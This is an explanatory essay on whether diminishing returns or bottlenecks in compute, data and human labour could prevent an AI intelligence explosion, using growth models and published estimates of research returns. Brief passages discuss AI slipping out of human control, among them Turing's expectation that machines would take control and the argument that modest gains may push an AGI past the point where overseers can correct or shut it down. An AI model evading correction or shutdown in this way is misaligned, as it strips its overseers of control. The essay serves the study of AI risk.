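# Might an intelligence explosion never occur? Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and the risk that remains

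## The question and the answer AISafety.info gives

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Researchers still disagree about whether it will ever happen. One economic reason for doubt is that improvements to AI may get harder to find, or research may run short of chips or data, which would stall the loop.

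AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, is a public question-and-answer site about the risk of human extinction from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. YouTuber Rob Miles started the site, and volunteers and paid editors write it. Its team describes the project in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the site tries to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and to include all the major positions where they disagree.

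AISafety.info answers the question "Might an intelligence explosion never occur?" in two parts. The first is that an explosion could be prevented by diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more research effort than the one before, or by limits on hardware, data or research. The second is that serious risk remains even without an explosion. These claims are easy to conflate, but they need different evidence.

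### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good had already described this loop in 1959, without the name, according to a timeline of such ideas in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The same timeline records that in 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control.

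Good left the repetition implicit. Toby Ord (2026) spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including building AI. Good's premises yield a better machine at every step, but they don't fix how much better it is or how long the step takes, so his "unquestionably" was too strong. Suppose the second machine is 10 points better than the first on some scale of ability, the third is 5 points better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires the gains to hold steady, or the steps to get shorter fast enough to make up for shrinking gains.

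Good's best-known line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote Good usually leave this condition out, according to a book excerpt that Gizmodo published. The condition shows that control was a separate question from growth from the start. Good still favored building such a machine, and the abstract of his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

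Recursive self-improvement is a broader term than intelligence explosion. It means AI systems helping to make better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates. Ord uses the term about this broadly, to cover both a laboratory where humans still do almost all the work and one where AI does all of it. Other writers use it more narrowly. AISafety.info's *What is recursive self-improvement?* gives the example of an AI with human-level research ability that designs a genius-level one, which then designs a supergenius-level one. That is already close to an intelligence explosion. The broad sense is more useful because the narrow one makes it hard even to state the possibility that AI improves AI and no explosion follows.

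According to AISafety.info's *What is an intelligence explosion?*, people now use the term "intelligence explosion" much less than they did, and more often discuss recursive self-improvement or "takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI goes past human ability.

### An older answer to the same question

The question is older than AISafety.info. It appears in the same words as the heading of section 2.9 of the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI describes the text as up to date as of 2013 and says it may not reflect its current views. The FAQ's answer is quite different from AISafety.info's and is mostly about philosophers.

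Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human cognitive abilities. MIRI replies that an intelligence explosion does not require the AI to be a classical computational system. Luke Muehlhauser's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011) includes the fuller reply that both men allow the brain to be a mechanical system of some sort. If the brain is a mechanism, engineers could in principle build another mechanism with the same abilities, digital or not.

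This works as a defence of what is possible in principle, but it is much weaker as a defence of a forecast. Today's AI systems are software on digital chips, and part of the reason to expect fast self-improvement is that people or other programs can edit software and run it on more and faster hardware, as AISafety.info points out in contrasting AI with human biology. If Penrose were right, these systems would stop short of human ability, and somebody would first have to invent a different kind of machine. MIRI could have given the better reply that the loop needs only a machine that is very good at AI research, not an emulation of the human mind. An argument that computers cannot reproduce everything a person does may not apply to that ability.

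John Searle and Ned Block also objected that certain kinds of machines cannot have a mind, in the sense of consciousness or of thoughts that are about something. MIRI answers that an explosion depends on a machine solving problems better than humans can across a wide variety of unpredictable environments, not on its having a mind in this sense. It cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who found the question of whether a machine can really think no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. MIRI's reply seems correct. In his own thought experiment, Searle grants that the machine's outward performance is flawless and denies only that it understands anything, and an explosion requires only the performance.

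MIRI next describes people who have no specific objection but expect hidden obstacles to emerge and slow or halt progress. It doesn't reply to this view, perhaps because nobody can test an obstacle that nobody has described. But the attitude was common among people who knew the field. By MIRI's account, 41% of participants at a 2006 conference called AI@50 said that machine intelligence would never reach the human level. The quantum computing expert Michael Nielsen was so uncertain that he put the probability of an explosion by 2100 somewhere between 0.2% and about 70%.

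The remaining reasons an intelligence explosion might never occur concern civilisation as a whole. A nuclear war or a large asteroid could do enough damage to prevent one, and a stable, worldwide totalitarian regime could block the technological development it requires. All of these are possible, but each would stop almost any other technology too.

MIRI left out a much milder case, in which people decide against an intelligence explosion. According to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (2025), the probability of an explosion depends partly on human choices and becomes far higher if companies take the risk of automating AI research. Ord lists rules that could hold the loop back: a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses at chosen levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches. If people kept to such rules, an explosion might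 never occur, even without a catastrophe or a tyranny to prevent it.

Section 2.9 omits the modern objection entirely. It doesn't mention diminishing returns or compute, the computing power available to train AI, run it and carry out experiments on it. Elsewhere, the FAQ mentions hardware and large datasets as accumulating resources that will help AI design, but it doesn't list them as things that might run out.

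MIRI addressed returns in a separate paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky quotes Anders Sandberg, who surveyed models of technological speed-up in 2010 and found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". That lack may explain why the FAQ doesn't discuss returns. A few computer scientists had written down growth equations, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985, but Ord describes that literature as little known even now. Without a model, it is hard to say how diminishing returns would affect the loop, and in 2013 the hidden obstacles had not yet been named.

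### What AISafety.info claims

AISafety.info's first claim is that diminishing returns, hardware, data and the limits of research could prevent an intelligence explosion. Steve Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives much the same list and adds complexity. The claim is modest because it requires only one limit that might turn out to be tight enough, and it would be odd to deny that any such limit exists. The claim comes with no probability, though most people who ask the question would like one.

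The second claim, that serious risk would remain without an explosion, matters more. If it is true, showing that diminishing returns would prevent an explosion does not show that AI is safe. Neither claim supports the other. Limits could prevent an explosion and remove the danger along with it, or an explosion could be coming and AI would have been dangerous even without one.

AISafety.info's companion answer, *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, gives the site's reasoning at more length. It names two prominent sceptics, the AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Ted Chiang, and covers several points of disagreement. One is whether an AI would need access to all of its own code. Stuart Armstrong thinks it would not, since it could create sub-agents or modify only part of itself.

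Deep learning, the method behind current AI, raises a harder objection. A deep learning system's abilities sit in a huge number of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer, and some people argue that an AI could not feasibly rework such a system. Early theorists had instead imagined a "seed AI", a program that people had designed piece by piece and that understood its own source code. AISafety.info responds that radical changes of approach have made unfeasible problems easy before, so self-improvement may be easier outside deep learning. It adds that an AI could improve itself without touching its weights, by improving the code that defines a network's architecture or collects its training data.

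The second response is much better because it describes what human AI researchers already do, while the first relies on a method that nobody has found yet. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, draws the same distinction between "easy" recursive self-improvement, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, and the "hard" kind, in which an AI rewrites itself into a more efficient version with the same memories and goals. Objections about tangled weights weaken the case for the hard kind but leave the easy kind largely unaffected, and the easy kind would be enough for Good's argument.

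Another question is whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work) would have any incentive to improve itself. This seems less important than it may once have, because an AI that follows its developer's instructions would not need an incentive of its own. Ord notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more and more of the work of building its successor.

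Two of AISafety.info's answers give different impressions of how settled this question is. *How might we get from artificial general intelligence to a superintelligent system?* calls it "hard to dispute" that a system's capability would begin to rise rapidly once it passed some threshold. The companion answer lists people who dispute a very similar claim.

The companion answer closes with a point that bears directly on the second claim. AISafety.info argues that even "fairly modest, concrete and reasonable improvements" may push an AGI past the point where people can control it, so the danger does not depend on hypothetical infinite improvement. If there is a level of ability at which human overseers can no longer correct an AI or shut it down, a finite gain is enough to reach it, whether improvement later speeds up or levels off. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but AISafety.info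 gives no evidence that this level is close, so it shows only that modest improvements might be enough.

### What "never occurs" can mean

Somebody who says that an intelligence explosion will never occur could be predicting any of several quite different futures.

In one of them, AI never contributes much to AI research. This would follow if Dreyfus and Penrose were right, and many of the 41% at AI@50 presumably expected it, but it has become very hard to believe. Ord notes that researchers used AI in 2016 to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, in 2022 to design a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, and by 2026 to help write the code of new AI systems and run experiments that improve them step by step.

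In another, AI contributes a great deal but progress does not keep accelerating. Suppose AI tools make research three times as fast and the factor then stays at three. Ten years of progress would take three years and four months. That would be an enormous change, including for anyone trying to regulate AI, but it would not be an explosion, because the speed-up does not lead to further speed-ups. Diminishing returns apply mainly to this case, where AI researchers get better but the remaining problems get harder at least as fast. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement allows for this case and for gains that quickly fizzle out.

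Progress might also accelerate for a while and then level off early. Many growth processes look exponential at first but turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve. Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models expects a real quantity to go to infinity, so in a sense everyone in the debate expects progress to level off, and they disagree about how high. A plateau many orders of magnitude above the starting point would not count against an intelligence explosion, because it would come after one. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore separate the question of whether progress will accelerate from the question of how far it can go before it meets physical limits.

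This form of the objection succeeds only if AI plateaus before it is far above human ability, and it is not obvious why it would. AISafety.info points to chess and Go, where AI went from matching the best human players to being far stronger within years. Rapid progress is easier in board games than in research, because the rules are fixed and a program can play itself as often as its makers like. Still, the example is evidence against the idea that AI would naturally stop improving at human level.

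All of these differ from the claim that an explosion is a long way off. Among the experts whose forecasts MIRI collected, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter accepted that an explosion may occur, but probably not in the 21st century. The distinction matters because some of the limits on AISafety.info's list may only delay an explosion, while others could prevent one. A shortage of chips may delay an explosion by years, but people can build more chips. If each improvement is so much harder than the last that better AI researchers cannot keep up, waiting will not remove the limit.

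## Diminishing returns: whether improvements get harder faster than AI gets better

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that improvements to AI get harder to find. People disagree about whether AI systems would get better at finding them fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Sceptics have mostly argued from other fields, where advances have long helped produce further advances without leading to an explosion.

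### Loops that did not explode

Chollet made the argument in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky quotes and answers passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet points out that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and investors with more money can make more. But he says bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the surrounding world hold such systems to "linear or sigmoidal improvement", meaning a straight line or an S-curve. His main example is science. He judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics moves little faster now than in 1920. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he stressed that progress had stayed linear even though the number of scientists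 and engineers was growing exponentially.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad explains the pattern by comparing research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish in the shallows go first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. The decline in farming was milder. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

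Thorstad thinks research slows mainly because of the problems themselves, and that this cause would remain if AI did the research. He grants that AI researchers would have an advantage over human ones, since research also slows because people must master an ever larger stock of knowledge, and AI is good at that. But even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement would compound into a large one over many rounds.

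Steve Newman makes a similar argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He imagines a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover its investment. Research does raise profits, which can fund more research, but the gains are too small for this loop to accelerate. Newman adds that teachers train other teachers and better chips run chip-design software faster, yet neither loop has led to runaway growth. He expects AI to follow an S-curve, or a series of them.

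Ted Chiang's *New Yorker* article "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" disputes the idea that programs could design better versions of themselves without end, according to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang compares self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Some compilers also optimise the code they translate, and programmers can produce a faster version of such a compiler by running it on its own source code. If they run the faster compiler on the same source code, they get the same program again, so the improvement ends after one round.

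This is diminishing returns at its most extreme, but the comparison leaves out the disputed question of whether an AI's improvements would make it better at finding more. The first round makes the compiler faster but no better at optimising, because it still applies the same list of tricks that its programmers wrote. An AI that does research could add to the list. The compiler still shows that a program's ability to work on itself is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

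A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses computer chess to argue that returns may diminish. A chess player whose Elo rating is 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64% of the time. Since the 1980s, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms have both grown exponentially, yet the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen in almost a straight line. If designing machines is similar, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its logarithm, then after a time T it would have reached only about T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. A machine that went from 1,000 units of intelligence to a million would only double its speed of improvement.

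Thorstad extends the point beyond chess by citing a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds hard to believe.

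The problem with the chess argument is that whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, with each extra 100 points multiplying the odds of winning by about 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, and neither measures what matters for this question, which is how much more AI research a better AI can do.

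### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for what an AI gains by putting its thinking into building a better AI. It is unknown whether the AI would get back more than it put in.

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, which was enough to double the number of neutrons every two minutes. The example shows how a small difference near a threshold can decide the kind of outcome. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that intelligence resembles uranium.

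He then describes the sceptic's position, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". If work w produces an improvement of only log(w), reinvesting the improvement adds almost nothing. With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the first round yields about 6.908 units, and putting those back in raises the yield to about 6.915. The third round adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. So if the chess argument carried over to AI research in this form, there would be no explosion.

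His case against the fizzle starts with human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so a large gain in ability did not need exponentially more evolution. He himself describes this version of the argument as incredibly oversimplified, and natural selection does not work the way a research laboratory does. His better argument is that people have reinvested the proceeds of farming, science and computing in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could put its gains straight back into whatever does the thinking. If this is right, those earlier advances did not lead to explosive growth partly because people could not use the gains to improve their own brains.

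Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet addresses some of the same points. He says that a graph of world GDP refutes the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. He broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a roughly linear pace, but blames human bureaucracy without offering evidence. When Chollet argues that researchers need ever longer training, Yudkowsky answers that each new human has to start from scratch, while knowledge held in software can be copied.

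Chollet also has a deeper reason for doubt: he thinks problem-solving ability lies mostly in civilisation's books, tools and institutions, so a better brain on its own would change little. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. Go, like board games generally, is an easy case. But Chollet's further claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI is hard to accept. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with no matching increase in computing power. He guesses progress might be 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous acceleration despite heavy diminishing returns.

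### A model of the loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example to show how the balance works. One AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. After two months and two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings slow down. The second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The doublings speed up if each needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, with the second taking a month and a half and the third a little over a month.

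Each doubling of AI capability also doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work and slows down if it takes more than twice as much. Ideas get harder to find in both cases.

Economists write the same thing as an equation. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

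The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speed-up is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. Yudkowsky's guess of a fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold speed-up corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, R^λ / A^β, which rises with more research and falls as software improves.

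As long as humans do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies and universities hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is called the returns to research effort, and it is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

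If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the time software takes to become a thousand times better (ten doublings) depends on r. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and the full improvement takes just under three years. At r = 1, every doubling takes six months, and the total is five years. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and the total is about 15 years.

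So if r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't halt, and it could still be very fast for a while. Forethought considers a case where software is already doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7. If λ, rather than β, is held at 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That may be roughly as fast as the most capable AI systems improve now, including the growth in chips and spending. If r were 3, on the same assumptions, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, then 12, then 7.6.

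For any r above 1, the equation gives infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that even growth heading towards such a point is harder to achieve than models like this one suggest, because the time needed to complete the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. The model is much more useful for showing whether progress speeds up or slows down than for showing how far it will go.

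### The evidence from computer chips

Computer chips are a common example of diminishing returns. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that sustaining this pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Despite this rise in research effort, r was far above the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while effort grew eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which puts r near 5. Forethought reports similar values for computing hardware, about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both may be somewhat too high.

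The eighteenfold fall is real, but it does not settle the question, because it measures only how much harder the work became and not how much better the chips became. If chips had done all the research on chips, these figures imply that there would have been about two million times as much research capacity by 2014, when the work needed only eighteen times as much. But people did the research, and the number of engineers does not double when the number of transistors does, so chip progress did not explode. The same explanation applies to Newman's example of chip-design software, because the software took over only part of the work.

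This doesn't mean r is 5 for AI. Chips are not AI software, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bloom's team measured effort in dollars, which buy laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. Counting researchers alone would give a lower r. r also looks much lower in other fields than in chips. Across the economy, research effort has grown faster than output per person, which suggests an r below 1. This weakens Yudkowsky's appeal to world GDP. GDP's exponential growth refutes Chollet's claim that such growth never happens, but if the inputs grew exponentially too, that growth doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself.

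Diminishing returns alone therefore do not determine whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Returns diminish at both r = 5 and r = 0.5, but only r = 5 gives an explosion.

### Estimates for AI software

Newman thought it was most important to watch how fast AI improves compared with the resources going into research, which is close to measuring r. He also suggested watching how much of the research AI does. When he wrote, he believed AI handled only routine coding and some preparation of training data. It now does much more, according to figures from the AI company Anthropic cited by Chan and colleagues. The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people giving no more than broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. AI does not yet do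 all the research, but the assumption that it could is no longer remote.

Forethought bases its estimates of r mainly on work by the research group Epoch, which compared gains in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of researchers. The last row of the table is Forethought's own rough calculation.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
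| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these figures are above 1. Chess, the example used in the Princeton post, is the exception and so the least favourable on the list. Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, as the field closest to the cutting edge of AI. It puts little trust in the last figure, which comes from dividing the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by growth of around 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

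Forethought then adjusts these estimates for what they leave out. They exclude improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. They also mostly reflect gains in doing the same things with less computing power, and including new abilities might plausibly double r again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Because all the data come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, Forethought lowers its guess to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where the stock of chips is fixed.

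The threshold falls within that range, and Forethought concludes, with suitable caution, that an explosion from software alone seems "at least decently likely". The adjustments are also educated guesses, and each is big enough to move an estimate of 1.4 far from the threshold or across it. The underlying measurements are also imperfect. Epoch looked at the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to operate each one. Counting researchers also doesn't account for changes in their average ability.

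In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues reached a somewhat stronger conclusion, judging that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. They warned that the data are limited and the models simplified. They relied on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third excludes a slowdown, because it lies entirely above 1.

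Using the average of the central estimates, they calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, the pace of progress would be ten times higher after about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

Thorstad would object to the first assumption. He argues that believers in an explosion extrapolate growth rates from one part of a curve over many orders of magnitude. A famous 1960 model, fitted to world population growth, implied an infinite population by 2026. The value of r must eventually fall, but the tenfold acceleration requires software to improve only about 360-fold. Image recognition improved by more than that between 2012 and 2022, if its efficiency doubled every nine months as Epoch estimates.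 Forethought also sees no good reason why the limit should lie just above human ability, since people are only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Thorstad's objection is much stronger against an explosion that carries AI a millionfold further than against one that makes progress ten times faster for a while.

The true r could be higher than the estimates. Chan and colleagues note that the model treats a better AI as equivalent to more researchers, although even a great many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, improvements in ability matter more than the model assumes. The model could also fail altogether during an intelligence explosion, because growth would be far faster than the few percent a year at which economists have tested similar equations.

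The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the usual expectation, shared by Chan and colleagues, that extra researchers will duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, r would be about the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take more than two and a half years instead of one and a half.

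One possible explanation is that the estimates attribute to researchers progress that came from extra computing power. The number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data, and Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upwards. Some of the best ideas also work well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains otherwise. If researchers had kept using 2012 chips, they might have found much less.

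## Bottlenecks: compute, data, human work and time

Diminishing returns make each improvement take more research effort, which a fast-growing workforce of AI researchers might supply. A bottleneck, by contrast, is one scarce input that holds back the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs become. If a laboratory has enough chips for only ten experiments a week, hiring a thousand more researchers would help it choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but it would still run only ten. So even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, an explosion follows only if no other input runs short.

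### Research compute

AI research needs cognitive labour, which I. J. Good's argument supplies in abundance, and compute for experiments, which it does not. Economists often combine two such inputs in this production function:

F = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, L is cognitive labour from people or AI, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

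Suppose a and σ are both 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the function simplifies to F = 2KL/(K+L). One unit of compute and one of labour give an effort of 1. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour raises effort to 1.82, and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998. No amount of AI labour can raise it above 2K. Effort then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

There is no such cap if σ is 1 or higher. At σ = 2, a thousand times as much labour multiplies effort by 266. At σ = 1, with a at 0.5, effort grows only with the square root of labour, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

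When σ is just below 1, the cap is high. With a still at 0.5, it is 16K at σ = 0.8 and 512K at σ = 0.9. Either cap would prevent acceleration from continuing forever but leave room for a great deal of it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. The more companies increased their compute per employee in response, the higher σ should be. The baseline estimate was 2.58, which means that AI labour could largely substitute for compute.

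They then tried another version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than just compute. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by the compute used to train a frontier model. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

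The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The baseline version uses the price of compute, so companies appear to have switched to an input that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace labor. The other version uses the price of an experiment near the size of a frontier model. Frontier models grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies spent more on them despite the higher price, which suggests they couldn't replace them with labor.

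Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if it changed, because their assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments for the whole decade. The baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way.

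The study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but they may learn little from small tests about what works at ever larger scales. A fixed ability to extrapolate would not remove the bottleneck. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but no more than that. To avoid this limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

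### The work AI cannot do

People could be a bottleneck too, if AI learned to do most research tasks but not all of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a large set of tasks and uses α (alpha) for the share AI can do. Here L is human labour alone, and σ measures how far plenty of work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is below 1, research output cannot exceed

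L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

however much AI labour there is. When AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the humans would produce by themselves. A factor of ten comes from moving all the human researchers to the tenth of the work that AI can't do. The other factor of ten comes from unlimited work on everything else, which partly compensates for the shortage. If one task could not compensate for another at all, the ceiling would be only ten times human output. If AI could do 99% of the tasks, with σ still at 0.5, it would be 10,000 times.

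So having a tenth of the work be hard to automate would not prevent a very large acceleration, but getting close to the ceiling takes a lot of AI labour. With α at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, Tadepalli's equations give about 11 times human output if AI supplies ten times as much labour as the humans, and about 55 times if it supplies a hundred times as much.

Tadepalli shows why learning the remaining tasks would not by itself let AI sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. When an AI learns a new task, the number of AI workers stays the same and the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Total output can never exceed human labour plus AI labour, and AI labour grows only if each chip gets more work done. Without gains in efficiency, a workforce of constant size faces ever harder problems, and progress slows. Efficiency gains alone are not enough either,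 because the tasks left to humans would then limit overall progress.

Tadepalli estimates both requirements from recent trends. For the range of tasks AI can do, he starts from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled human. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, he estimates returns of 3.45, and anything above 1 meets the requirement. For efficiency, he estimates returns of only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion.

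The 3.45 figure assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, which is a strong assumption. Deciding which project to abandon may take an experienced researcher an afternoon, and AI could still be worse at that than at a month of programming. But Chan and colleagues report that AI is sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, which is some evidence against this worry. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and this is a more serious problem. If experiments are a tight bottleneck, 49% is too high. On the other hand, the model counts better-than-human research judgement only as an efficiency gain, which may make 49% too low.

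### Data

Data is scarcest where AI learns by imitating people. After 2028, new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress, according to Chan and colleagues. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is already better than they are. Developers have avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from automatic checks of its own attempts.

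In much AI research, an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, feedback may have to come from slower, noisier and more expensive experiments. This difference matters for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because the loop needs data about AI research, which is among the easiest kinds to generate.

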